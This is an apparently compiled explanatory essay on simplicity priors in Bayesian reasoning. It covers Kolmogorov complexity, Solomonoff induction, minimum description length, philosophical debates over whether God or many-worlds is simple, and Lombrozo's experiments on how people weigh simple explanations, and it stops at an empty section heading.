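# Simplicity of hypotheses: human judgement, formal measures and the choice of priors

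## What is a simplicity prior, and how is simplicity measured formally?

A simplicity prior assigns higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses before the data are considered. A hypothesis here is any claim or model definite enough to make some observations more probable than others. The prior is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Occam's razor is named after the 14th-century philosopher William of Ockham, although Aristotle had already given a version of it. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several formal measures of simplicity. These do not all measure the same property, and they often differ from people's own judgements of simplicity.

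Some preference of this kind is hard to avoid, because many laws can fit the same data equally well. Suppose someone drops a weight and records its position s at several times t. Galileo's law for the fall is s = a + ut + ½gt², with three adjustable numbers: the starting position a, the starting speed u and the acceleration due to gravity g. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, point out that a cubic law, which has a fourth adjustable number, will fit at least as well, and that a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all n measurements exactly. We can also add the term c(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ) to any law that fits, where t₁ to tₙ are the times of the measurements. The term is zero at each of those times, so the new law fits equally well for any value of c, and we can choose c to make it predict any position at the next moment.

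In 1608, Galileo let a ball roll down a slope and fly off the end, and seven measurements from the experiment survive. A sixth-degree polynomial fits all seven exactly, while a quadratic law misses them slightly. The polynomial's predictions for greater heights are wildly inaccurate, but physicists would reject it before testing them. Jefferys and Berger remark that neither Galileo nor a modern student would even consider the sixth-degree equation.

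### Bayes' rule and the two places where simplicity can enter

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has a place for such a preference. The *prior* P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before the data are in. The *likelihood* P(D|H) is the probability of the data D if H is true. The *posterior* P(H|D) is the probability of H once the data are in. For two competing hypotheses the rule reads:

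P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose an observer's prior odds are 1,000 to 1 that a coin is fair rather than two-headed. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 with a fair coin and are certain with a two-headed one, so after ten heads the odds are about even. An eleventh head makes the two-headed coin about twice as probable as the fair one, while a single tail would rule out the two-headed coin.

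MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, explains that simplicity can affect either the prior odds or the likelihoods. A simplicity prior gives the simpler hypothesis higher prior odds. Alternatively, one can set the prior odds even and rely on the likelihoods, which already penalise hypotheses that could have fitted almost any data.

In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed an early simplicity prior, which gives higher probability to laws with fewer adjustable parameters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, Jeffreys later gave each law the prior 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the sum of the order, the degree and the absolute values of the coefficients when the law is written as a differential equation. Karl Popper objected in 1959 that favouring simpler laws in this way breaks the rules of probability. Every straight line is also a parabola whose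 squared term has coefficient zero, so "the law is linear" entails "the law is parabolic", and no claim can be more probable than something it entails. This is easily fixed by counting a curve as a parabola only if its squared term is not zero. A harder problem is that most hypotheses are not differential equations, so the scheme does not cover them. Jeffreys did not know whether anyone would ever state the idea precisely enough to cover all laws.

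### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that applies to anything one can write down as a string of bits. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program that any other computer can run. This is the *reference machine*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

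K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Grünwald illustrates the idea in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 bits each. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and a program of roughly 7,200 bits can print it. Most strings are patternless. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings to serve as programs, so fewer than one string in 500 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string.

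Background knowledge can shorten a description. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y as input. If x repeats a long sequence many times and y contains one copy of it, K(x|y) is small even when K(x) is large.

No program can compute K for every string. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no general test can identify them all in advance. A proof by contradiction rules out any other method. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute K for any string. Add a routine of, say, 1,000 bits that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. The combined program is 11,000 bits long, yet it prints a string that, by assumption, no program shorter than a million bits can print. The length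 of any program that prints x is still an upper bound on K(x). The value of K also depends on the reference machine, but for any two machines the difference never exceeds a constant that is the same for every string.

### From program length to probability: the Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff's aim was prediction, and for that he needed probabilities. The construction goes as follows.

1. Feed the reference machine random bits, one flip of a fair coin for each. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). A ten-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024, and every further bit halves it.
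2. Keep the programs whose output begins with the observed data x, and discard the rest. Count each program only up to the last bit it needs, so that the same program with idle bits tacked on does not count again.
3. Add up the weights of the programs that remain:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, compare M for the data followed by a 0 with M for the data followed by a 1.

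Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reach the same sum from a starting point that does not appear to favour short programs. If every bit string of length 1,000 has the same weight, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, then a program that needs only its first 10 bits occurs 2⁹⁹⁰ times among them, once for each way of filling the other 990. Its total weight is therefore 2⁹⁹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰. Shorter programs get more weight because they leave more bits to fill, and so occur more often. They regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. But the argument assumes that giving equal weight to the bit strings of one particular machine is the neutral starting point, and someone who doubts that simpler hypotheses are more often true has no reason to accept that assumption.

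The Solomonoff prior sums over all programs that reproduce the data, so its predictions can differ from those of the shortest program alone. Suppose exactly four programs reproduce the data: one of 10 bits, two of 12 and one of 13. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 2 : 1, so the shortest program has 8/13 of the total, about 62%. If it predicts that the next bit is 0 and the other three predict 1, the Solomonoff prior gives 0 a probability of 62%, while the shortest program alone would give it 100%. Rathmanner and Hutter connect the sum with both Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations and Ockham's advice to keep the simplest, since it includes every such program but gives shorter ones more weight. They add that the shortest program usually dominates the sum, so M(x) is approximately 2^(−K(x)), and people often use the two interchangeably for rough purposes.

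In the version described so far, every program prints one definite sequence, which seems awkward for coin tosses because no short program will reproduce them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Occam's Razor*, prefers a version in which programs assign probabilities to sequences. A very short program can then express the hypothesis that the coin is fair by giving equal probability to all 2ᴺ sequences of N tosses. Each hypothesis H gets the prior 2^(−K(H)). Rathmanner and Hutter report that predictions from the mixture of hypotheses weighted by these priors agree with M up to a constant factor.

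### Two-part codes and minimum description length

Nobody can compute K or M, so statisticians use less expressive languages in which they can always find the shortest description. They usually use a *two-part code*, a message that first states the hypothesis and then states the data using that hypothesis. The principle of *minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, is to pick the hypothesis that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L is a length in bits. If H assigns probabilities to data, then L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), because there are few short codewords and a good code uses them for the data that H makes probable.

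A coin lands heads in 80 of 100 tosses. If the coin is fair, each outcome has a probability of ½ and takes one bit to encode, so the whole record takes 100 bits. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, a head takes −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, and a tail takes −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits, so the record takes about 72 bits. The message must also include the bias. Grünwald allows nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, so specifying one takes log₂ 9, or about 3 bits. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) describes a finer scale with n + 1 values for n tosses, here 101, so specifying one takes 6.7 bits.

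| Hypothesis about the record | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bias 0.8, one of nine values | 3.2 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| Bias 0.80, one of 101 values | 6.7 | 72.2 | 78.9 |
| The exact sequence, written out | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Describing the data with the biased coin takes about 25 fewer bits than with the fair coin. With 60 heads instead of 80, it would take slightly more than the fair coin's 100 bits, because the data would need 97.1 bits and the nine-valued parameter 3.2. Adding the parameter shortens the total description only if it saves more bits on the data than it takes to state, and the number it takes depends on the code. If the parameter can take nine values, the biased coin gives the shorter description from 61 heads upwards, but if it can take 101 values, 66 heads are needed. This dependence on the code is the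 known weakness of the method. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that for models with very many parameters, such as neural networks, someone has to choose how precisely to state the parameters, and that this choice shifts the balance between complexity and fit.

A codeword of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), so minimising L(H) + L(D|H) means picking the hypothesis with the largest product of prior and likelihood, where the prior is 2^(−L(H)). The 25 bits saved on the coin correspond to odds of about 26 million to one. Like the rule that relies on the shortest program, the two-part code uses only one hypothesis. Grünwald shows that averaging over all the candidate hypotheses never gives a longer code than this, and for this record averaging over the nine biases saves another tenth of a bit.

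### The flexibility penalty

Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* gives a minimal example, which we can consider with equal priors. Someone rolls a die that has 6, 12 or 60 sides, and the result is a 5. The probability of that result is 1/6, 1/12 or 1/60, depending on the die, so the roll favours the six-sided die over the others by 2 to 1 and 10 to 1. The 60-sided die is less favoured because it spreads its probability over so many results that did not occur, not because anyone called the six-sided die simpler or gave it a higher prior.

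The same happens with models that have adjustable parameters. MacKay asks what rule lies behind the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One model is "add n to the previous number"; another computes each number from the previous one by a cubic formula with three adjustable fractions. Both can reproduce the sequence exactly. MacKay gives the two models equal priors and lets every whole number involved range from −50 to 50 (from 1 to 50 for the denominators of the fractions). The additive model produces the sequence only if both the starting value and n are right, which has a probability of 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. For the cubic model the probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², since nearly all settings of its fractions produce a different sequence. The odds are therefore forty million to one in favour of the additive model. Other ranges would change these odds, as MacKay grants, but would still favour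 the additive model.

In the coin example, the flexible model is that the coin has some bias between 0 and 1, with all values equally probable beforehand. If the flexible model and the fair coin have equal priors, a record with 50 heads gives odds of about 8 to 1 for the fair coin, even though the flexible model fits just as well when its bias is set to 0.5. At 60 heads the two are almost level, and at 80 heads the odds are about 23 million to 1 for the flexible model.

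MacKay's formula explains the size of the penalty. The probability of the data under a model is roughly the likelihood at the best parameter setting, multiplied by the fraction of the parameter's original range that remains plausible after seeing the data. After 100 tosses with 80 heads, about a tenth of the range from 0 to 1 remains plausible. A factor of one tenth corresponds to 3.3 bits, close to the 3.2 bits that the two-part code uses to name one bias out of nine. Vitányi and Li describe another code in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Its message gives the number of heads, then the record's position in a list of all records with that number of heads. The message for this record is 75.5 bits long, which is exactly the flexible model's probability for the record converted into bits.

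The flexibility penalty and the simplicity prior are distinct, even though they agree closely here. *It's all in your head* (2026) distinguishes them as an automatic razor and a manual one, and mentions the view that a Bayesian doesn't need the manual one. The last row of the table, the hypothesis that the coin was bound to land in exactly the recorded order, is a good reason to doubt that view. This hypothesis is as inflexible as possible and gives the data a probability of 1, so at equal priors it would be favoured over the fair coin by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Only a low prior can prevent this, and description length supplies one, since the hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down. One could instead divide a single prior among 2¹⁰⁰ such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence, but that is also a decision about priors.

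A model can also get longer without becoming more flexible. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, an online textbook, adds to the fair-coin model a bias parameter that the model never uses. This lengthens the program and raises the parameter count, but it doesn't change the range of data the model can produce or the probability it gives the record. A small flexibility penalty doesn't guarantee good predictions either. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) constructs cases in which the model that gives the observed data the higher probability does worse on new data.

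### Five senses of "simple"

Description length and flexibility are the two senses of simplicity that have a full mathematical theory. Three others matter just as much in science and everyday judgement.

Philosophers have mostly called a theory simpler if it postulates fewer things, or fewer kinds of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this parsimony, distinguishes it from elegance (having few and concise principles), and notes that the two tend to conflict. For example, astronomers who postulated the planet Neptune added an entity to the solar system, but this let them keep the laws of motion unchanged.

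Economy of causes is a narrower idea. *Root simplicity* is the number of causes that an explanation leaves unexplained, and an explanation with fewer is simpler. If the lamp and the radio go off together, a power cut explains both with one unexplained cause, while a burnt-out bulb and a broken radio are two. If a fallen tree caused the power cut, the explanation includes one more cause, but only the fallen tree is unexplained, so the number is still one.

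The length of a hypothesis's description depends on the language used. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of an equation that is simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. Flexibility depends instead on how many possible observations the hypothesis rules out. "The coin has some bias" is short but flexible, because it allows any sequence of tosses, while an exact record of 100 tosses is long but rules out every other sequence.

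Finally, *processing ease* is how little effort a person needs to understand and use a hypothesis. It depends on memory, training and familiarity, none of which appears in the definition of K. For example, a very short program can generate the digits of π, but a reader shown a thousand of them from partway through the expansion will see no pattern.

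## Why can a short sentence describe a complicated hypothesis?

In reply to Occam's razor, the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein suggested that no explanation could be simpler than "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The accusation has 48 characters, or 384 bits at eight bits per character, and anyone can make it about any event. If sentence length measured the simplicity of a hypothesis, this one would count as simpler than most scientific hypotheses.

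Yudkowsky opens *Occam's Razor* with this joke. He argues that words are labels for concepts the listener already has, so the speaker sends only the labels. We could shorten the accusation further by agreeing to call it "Fnord!", which takes 48 bits, but the hypothesis would be no simpler. The speaker must first explain what "Fnord!" means, which takes the original 384 bits plus 48 for the new word. But the abbreviation saves space from the second use onwards (two accusations take 768 bits in full and 528 with the abbreviation, definition included), which is a good reason for a language to have short words for whatever its speakers mention often. "Witch" is short because people have talked about witches a great deal, and they could do that without working out what a witch is or how she does it.

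Yudkowsky's other example is the Norse explanation of lightning, that a powerful agent, Thor, was angry. Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, take much longer to explain to a person, who may have to learn calculus first. But a program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far easier to write than one that simulates an emotional mind. Anger seems simple because people don't see the neural circuitry that produces it. They can guess what an angry neighbour will do partly by imagining being angry themselves, which relies on processes in their own brains that the sentence "Thor was angry" doesn't describe.

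In symbols, the complexity of a hypothesis h that a listener experiences is roughly the conditional complexity K(h | listener), with everything the listener knows as the extra input. The formal simplicity prior uses K(h), without that help. If c stands for the concepts that h relies on, then

K(h) ≤ K(c) + K(h | c) + a small constant

because one way to produce h is to build the concepts first and then combine them. For Thor, K(h | c) is small and K(c), on Yudkowsky's view, is enormous. For Maxwell's equations both terms are modest, but a listener who lacks calculus doesn't have c, so K(h | listener) includes the cost of the mathematics. The inequality only sets an upper limit. To conclude that K(h) is large for Thor, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that no program can reproduce an angry mind without something like the machinery of anger. That is plausible, but it isn't a theorem.

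### The witch as a two-part code

Saying that a witch did it tells a listener little about the data, even if the listener already has the concept of a witch. Suppose someone observes the sequence 0101010101 and sends it to a friend with a two-part code, hypothesis first and data second. Let w be the number of bits needed to say that a witch did it, and suppose that the rule "alternate, starting with 0" takes 20 bits. The table ignores the few bits needed to say how long the sequence is.

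| Message | Total for 10 digits | Total for 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| The digits as they stand | 10 | 1,000 |
| "A witch did it", then the digits | w + 10 | w + 1,000 |
| The alternation rule | 20 | 20 |
| "A witch made it alternate" | w + 20 | w + 20 |

Witchcraft permits every sequence, so after naming the witch the sender still has to spell out the data. Yudkowsky calls the accusation a useless prologue. "She did it" is short because "it" stands for all the data that the hypothesis was supposed to explain. Jean-Louis Dessalles (2008), in *Conceptual Complexity*, makes a related point about a picture of a window. The window seems simple, but "a window" describes a whole class of objects, while Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest description that singles out this one.

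A reader of *Occam's Razor* objected that a witch would be more likely to produce a neat sequence like 01010101 than a messy one like 00011011. Yudkowsky replied that the message would then consist of the accusation, a program for the pattern and the coded data, and asked why the accusation should not be left out. Suppose it takes w bits to name the witch, and witches produce 0101010101 a quarter of the time. The data then take only 2 more bits, for a total of w + 2. If w is below 8, this is shorter than the 10 bits needed under pure chance, so the reader is right that the sequence can be evidence for a witch over a fair coin. But "something here favours alternation" also encodes the data in 2 bits, without mentioning a witch. The w bits would be justified only if naming her shortened the description of several things together, for example if coins alternated and milk turned sour only on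 the days she was at home.

By the same measure, Thor was a simpler hypothesis for the Norse than Yudkowsky allows. Any description of their whole world already had to include angry people, so a description that added Thor could reuse the concept of an angry agent and be only slightly longer. But the hypothesis fitted the data poorly, because Thor's anger doesn't explain why lightning tends to strike tall trees, and each such fact has to be added separately. If a god intended lightning to behave exactly as Maxwell's equations require, the description would have to include the equations as well as the god.

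### Storms and sea-dragons

If people judge hypotheses by K(h | listener), different people should find different hypotheses simple. *Occam’s Razor, Complexity of Verbal Descriptions, and Core Concepts*, an essay discussed on the online forum LessWrong by April 2011, illustrates this with a shipwreck. "A storm destroyed it" is a simpler explanation than "a green scaly sea-dragon with three horns destroyed it". But in a world where such dragons were common and storms unheard of, people would have a word for the dragons, perhaps "blicks". They would say that a blick destroyed the ship, and would need a long phrase about falling rain, strong gusts and gigantic electrical discharges to describe a storm.

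The essay defends judging hypotheses by verbal length as a sensible heuristic for everyday life, because short descriptions fit what the observer already believes, and most people's beliefs about everyday matters are accurate. That seems right, but it means the heuristic works for a different reason from the one behind the formal prior. A storm is physically very complicated, but the word is short because storms are common, just as an efficient code gives short codewords to probable events. If storms cause half of all wrecks, naming the storm should take one bit, however complicated the weather is. Verbal length is thus a rough record of past frequencies. It is a poor guide where people have no such record, as with the origin of the universe, and it misleads where they talk about something far more often than they meet it, as with witches.

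The essay suggests the linguist Morris Swadesh's list of core vocabulary, whose English entries are mostly words of one syllable, as a source of concepts that every human finds simple. A commenter pointed out that Swadesh wanted words that keep their meaning over time, so that linguists could compare related languages, and that "snake" and "knee" are hardly basic concepts. Another noted that the list also includes "good", "bad" and "because", which are extremely hard to define. In *Vocabulary*, Kornai (2021) writes that neither linguistics nor psychology has a single notion of simplicity, so the simplest layer of vocabulary is hard to define in theory and hard to find in practice. He distinguishes common words from basic ones, and only basic words would help measure how complex a concept is.

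According to the essay's author, an artificial intelligence would presumably also prefer models with simple descriptions, but might have a different sense of "simple". It might therefore arrive at very different explanations of the world, or at least a different hierarchy of concepts, and people would then find it hard to communicate with the machine. The author wonders whether building the core vocabulary into it would help.

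One commenter replied that the gap is smaller than this suggests. He argued that human understanding is quite a good guide to description length, even though natural language is a bad one. With a little work, people can see that gravity is a simpler explanation than "intelligent falling", in which a mind pushes every object down, and that an external world is simpler than a solitary mind that happens to imagine one in every detail. Neither he nor the author offers data, and his examples are easy because in each the worse hypothesis contains the better one. The mind that directs the falling must make it follow the law of gravity, so we can remove the mind without losing any predictions. People may well be good at spotting such redundancy but bad at comparing hypotheses when neither contains the other.

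### Is God a simple hypothesis?

The physicist Don Page (2008) observes that religion and science commonly assume that the simpler of two equally good explanations is more probable, though neither can prove it. Disputes about theism are therefore often about which hypothesis is simpler. A writer in UnHerd says that "God did it" is certainly simpler to say than that the universe emerged from quantum fluctuations in space-time, but still takes Occam's razor to be an argument against God.

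The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends the opposite view in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (2010). In an extract from his book *Was Jesus God?*, he calls a hypothesis simple if it postulates few things, of few kinds, with few and simply describable properties, so his argument doesn't depend on how short the sentence is. In his example, a detective finds John's fingerprints on a safe and the missing sum in John's garage. John may have robbed the safe. Or David may have robbed it while George impersonated John, Tony planted the fingerprints for fun, and Stephen hid the takings of another robbery in the garage. Both stories predict the evidence, and we believe the first because it postulates one person doing one thing.

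Swinburne argues that theism does even better by this standard. It postulates one being with essentially one property, everlasting omnipotence. Perfect freedom is merely the absence of irrational desires, and an absence is always simpler than a presence. Knowledge follows from omnipotence, because a being that can bring about a third world war must know that there have been two so far. Goodness follows as well, since a being that knows what is good and has no contrary desires will do it. Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, points out that much of this argument depends on the premise that infinite degrees of a property are simpler than very large finite ones. Swinburne supports this premise with Newton's theory of gravity, which gave every particle the power to attract every other particle in the universe. In 1689 the theory was far more probable than its countless rivals that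 fitted the evidence equally well, and he attributes this to the simplicity of such unlimited powers. A physical first cause, by contrast, would need a particular mass, a particular charge and so on, each of which would make the hypothesis more complicated.

The best-known reply is from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued in *The God Delusion* that a divine designer "would have to be complex enough" to need explaining just as living things do. *Who designed the designer* fairly objects that he is notoriously unclear about what he means by complex. After debating Swinburne at the Royal Institution, Dawkins (2023) wrote in *Whatever “Divine Simplicity” means to Theologians* that Swinburne means simplicity in the scientific sense, not the special sense of having no parts, in which theologians have long called God simple. Dawkins thinks that this ruins Swinburne's argument.

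Scott Alexander gives a more precise version of the objection in *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate*. He notes that counting entities gives absurd results. By that measure, the theory that an alien arranged Napoleon's rise is simpler than the usual theory, because it needs one alien rather than thousands of Frenchmen. Alexander is responding to Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who describes God as a mind without limits. Adelstein compares this to the theory that the laws of physics hold everywhere, which is simpler than the theory that they fail in one random patch. Alexander answers that removing a limit means adding a capability. If removing limits made things simpler, a starship would be easier to build than a biplane, since it is an aircraft with fewer limits.

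The starship is a weaker reply than it looks, because Alexander treats "complex" and "capable" as the same thing, as he concedes in a footnote. They can differ. A program that prints all the whole numbers is very short, while one that stops at some arbitrary 1,000-digit number needs about 3,300 more bits to specify that number. Adelstein is therefore right that a limit can add bits. But removing the limit saves bits only if we already have a short program for the unlimited version, and nobody has one for thinking. The minds that anyone has been able to examine depend on intricate machinery. As evidence, Alexander lists the effects of brain damage, drugs and anaesthesia, the edge-detecting circuits in the visual cortex, and artificial neural networks, which do similar computations without a soul.

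Swinburne would not accept that God's mind works like this. He holds that having a belief is a property "too primitive to be defined", and that God has all his beliefs directly, with no brain to sustain them. Theism is short in a language where "person", "belief" and "good" are basic terms, but nobody knows how to write it in a language of bare computing steps. The comparison with Newton does not solve this problem, because anyone can calculate an orbit from the law of gravity and the masses, positions and speeds of the planets, whereas omnipotence and perfect freedom predict nothing until we add some account of what is good and how a mind would recognise it. Swinburne says only that a good God would quite probably create an orderly universe with human beings in it, and that such a universe is very improbable otherwise. For his argument to succeed in terms of a two-part code, theism must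 save more bits on the data than it takes to specify God, and neither he nor his critics can calculate how many bits that specification takes.

### Many worlds, few laws

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics raises the same problem without any minds in the hypothesis. Physicists describe a quantum system by a wave function, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. Suppose a detector measures whether a particle is "up" or "down", and the two results are equally likely. According to the equation alone, the wave function afterwards has two parts, one in which the detector reads "up" and one in which it reads "down". Experimenters see only one reading, so textbooks usually add a rule that a measurement makes the wave function collapse at random to one of its parts. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping this rule. Both readings then occur, each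 in its own world with its own copy of the experimenter, and the two worlds have practically no further effect on each other.

If we count things, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics must be among the least simple hypotheses ever proposed, since it multiplies worlds that no one outside them can observe. Its defenders count laws instead. The collapse rule is an extra law, and a vague one, because it has to specify what a measurement is. Deleting it shortens the program. The additional worlds are part of the program's output, which doesn't add to its Kolmogorov complexity, just as a program that prints all the whole numbers doesn't get longer as it runs. Astronomers did not reject distant galaxies for adding billions of stars to the universe, and the defenders see no reason to treat worlds differently.

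The formal measure itself raises a better objection to many-worlds than the number of worlds does. The Solomonoff prior gives weight to programs whose output begins with the observer's data, so a program that prints the whole wave function must also pick out the record of one particular experimenter. After 100 measurements with two equally probable results there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, so picking one takes 100 bits. A collapse theory needs the same 100 bits to state which random results occurred, so this requirement favours neither theory. Many-worlds also needs a rule for weighting the worlds. If a measurement gives "up" nine times out of ten, counting the two kinds of outcome would still suggest even odds. Physicists use the Born rule, which takes the probabilities from the squared size of each part of the wave function. Some defenders believe they can derive this rule from the rest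 of the theory, but critics reply that every such derivation adds an assumption, which would have to go into the program.

The formal comparison therefore depends on whether a rule for collapse is longer than a rule for finding and weighting observers. Many-worlds may well have the shorter description, because both theories include the Born rule but only the collapse theory includes a precise definition of measurement. But the difference in length is between two short pieces of program that nobody has written out in full, and it is much smaller than the slogan "one law instead of two" suggests.

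### Is the simplicity of mathematics only an intuition?

The claim that equations are simple and minds are complex is open to an obvious challenge. Mathematics feels simpler than psychology to a physicist, but no one can look up the true prior probabilities of hypotheses to check whether they favour mathematics. That feeling may be another case of K(h | listener), where the listener has spent years learning calculus. Explanations in terms of agents have also worked very well for most of history, since other people and animals cause much of what matters to people.

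The claim that Maxwell's equations are simple doesn't rest on feeling alone. We can write them in a formal language and count the symbols, and the length of any working program that simulates them is an upper limit on their complexity. The claim that minds are complex is less secure, because failing to find a short program for a mind doesn't prove that none exists. There may even be a fairly short program for intelligence in general, as opposed to Thor with his particular temper. And if physical laws are simple and produced human brains, we could specify a brain by stating the laws, the initial conditions, and where and when to look. That description could be much shorter than a list of all the brain's connections, although the place and time might themselves take a very long description. This doesn't support the idea of a mind that comes before physics, because the description derives the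 mind from physics.

One could also choose a reference machine that has a mind as a built-in instruction, which would give the Thor hypothesis a short description. The choice of machine can change K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Here that program would have to include a mind, so its length is the quantity in dispute.

The comparison between gravity and intelligent falling still holds. Any program that specifies both a mind and the law it enforces can, with a short addition, print only the law, so on any machine the law alone is at most slightly more complex than the pair. This is enough to reject the witch who made the sequence alternate and a Thor who obeys Maxwell's equations as simpler explanations, but not Swinburne's God, because Swinburne thinks God's goodness gives us reason to expect the general character of the laws. If someone could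 derive the laws from a short description of a good being, theism would be the shorter hypothesis, but nobody has produced such a derivation.

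## What do people count as simple when they compare explanations?

To measure how strongly people prefer simple explanations, psychologists have used small examples in which they can change the number of causes in an explanation and the probability of each cause separately. Arguments about witches and gods can't be used for this because the hypotheses differ in so many other ways.

A 1993 experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall shows why it matters to separate simplicity from probability. Participants read about Cheryl, who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They thought pregnancy was a better explanation than a combination of three causes: she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had caught a virus. Three such things rarely happen together, and multiplying the participants' own estimates made the combination less probable than pregnancy, so someone who cared only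 about probability would have given the same answer.

### One disease or two?

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked people to play a doctor whose alien patient has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels, and nothing else causes either symptom. Participants picked the most satisfying explanation from a list of the single diseases and the pairs. They weren't told how common the diseases were, and 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

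This could still be a judgement of probability. If each disease affects 50 of the 750 aliens, independently of the others, an alien has Tritchet's syndrome with probability 1/15 and both of the other diseases with probability 1/225, so the single disease is 15 times as probable. In fact, 39% of the participants said they chose it because one disease was more likely than two. Another 39% said one disease was enough to account for both symptoms, and only 17% appealed to simplicity.

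In her second experiment Lombrozo told 144 people how many aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50, while the other two diseases ranged from 50 aliens each to more than 600. This gave eight conditions of 18 people, with odds from 15 to 1 in favour of the single disease to 10 to 1 against it. In a third experiment, 108 people watched screens full of aliens, some of which had tested positive, instead of being told the numbers. The table gives five of the eight conditions, four of which she also used in the third experiment. The middle column shows what we would expect if people "matched" probabilities, so that 33% of them chose an explanation with a 33% chance of being true.

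| Odds, one disease : two | Aliens with Tritchet's, Morad's, Humel | Choosing one disease if choices match the odds | Choosing one disease, numbers on paper | Choosing one disease, cases on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 50, 50, 50 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 : 10 | 50, 195, 214 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2 : 3 | 50, 250, 220 | 40% | 61% | – |
| 1 : 2 | 50, 268, 280 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 : 10 | 50, 610, 620 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

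People responded to the base rates, but not enough to cancel their preference for a single disease. Even when two diseases were ten times as probable as one, seven of the 18 people who read the numbers chose the single disease.

Lombrozo used a regression to work out how large the preference was. If the share of people choosing an explanation equals the probability that a Bayesian would give it, Bayes' rule becomes a straight line once we take logarithms:

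ln(share choosing one disease / share choosing two) = c + b × ln(odds from the base rates)

For an unbiased group, c is 0 and b is 1. If people gave the base rates too little weight, b would be below 1, and if they favoured the single disease before considering the base rates, c would be above 0. The fitted slope b was 0.795, which is statistically compatible with 1, and the constant c was 1.306 in size. The group therefore behaved as if it had multiplied the odds for the single disease by e^1.306, or about 3.7, which Lombrozo rounds to four (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). If the odds were otherwise even, the simpler explanation would have a prior of 3.7/4.7, or 79%. For the 1 : 10 condition, the formula gives 37%, close to the 39% she observed.

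The factor of four describes the group and may not describe any individual in it. Suppose that a third of the people in the on-screen experiment ignored the frequencies and always chose the one-disease explanation, while the rest matched the odds. We would then expect 96%, 65%, 56% and 39% in the four conditions, which is close to the observed 96%, 59%, 56% and 41%. On this account, most people have no simplicity prior, and a minority follow a much cruder rule.

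People who chose the single disease as the explanation also tended to remember it as more common than it had been. In the on-screen experiment, about 7% of the aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms. At odds of 1 : 2, people who had chosen this disease estimated 19% on average, and the others estimated 8%. At 1 : 10, the average estimates were 29% and 10%, but individual estimates varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

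Her last experiment is the most informative about where the preference comes from. At odds of 2 : 3, 61% had chosen one disease when they had to work out how many aliens had both of the others. When Lombrozo told people that about 73 aliens had both, only 17% chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one reduced the share less, to 46%, and in that group people who failed a maths problem about joint probabilities were more likely to choose one disease. She concluded that people use simplicity to set a prior when they lack clear information about probability.

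### All causes, or only the unexplained ones?

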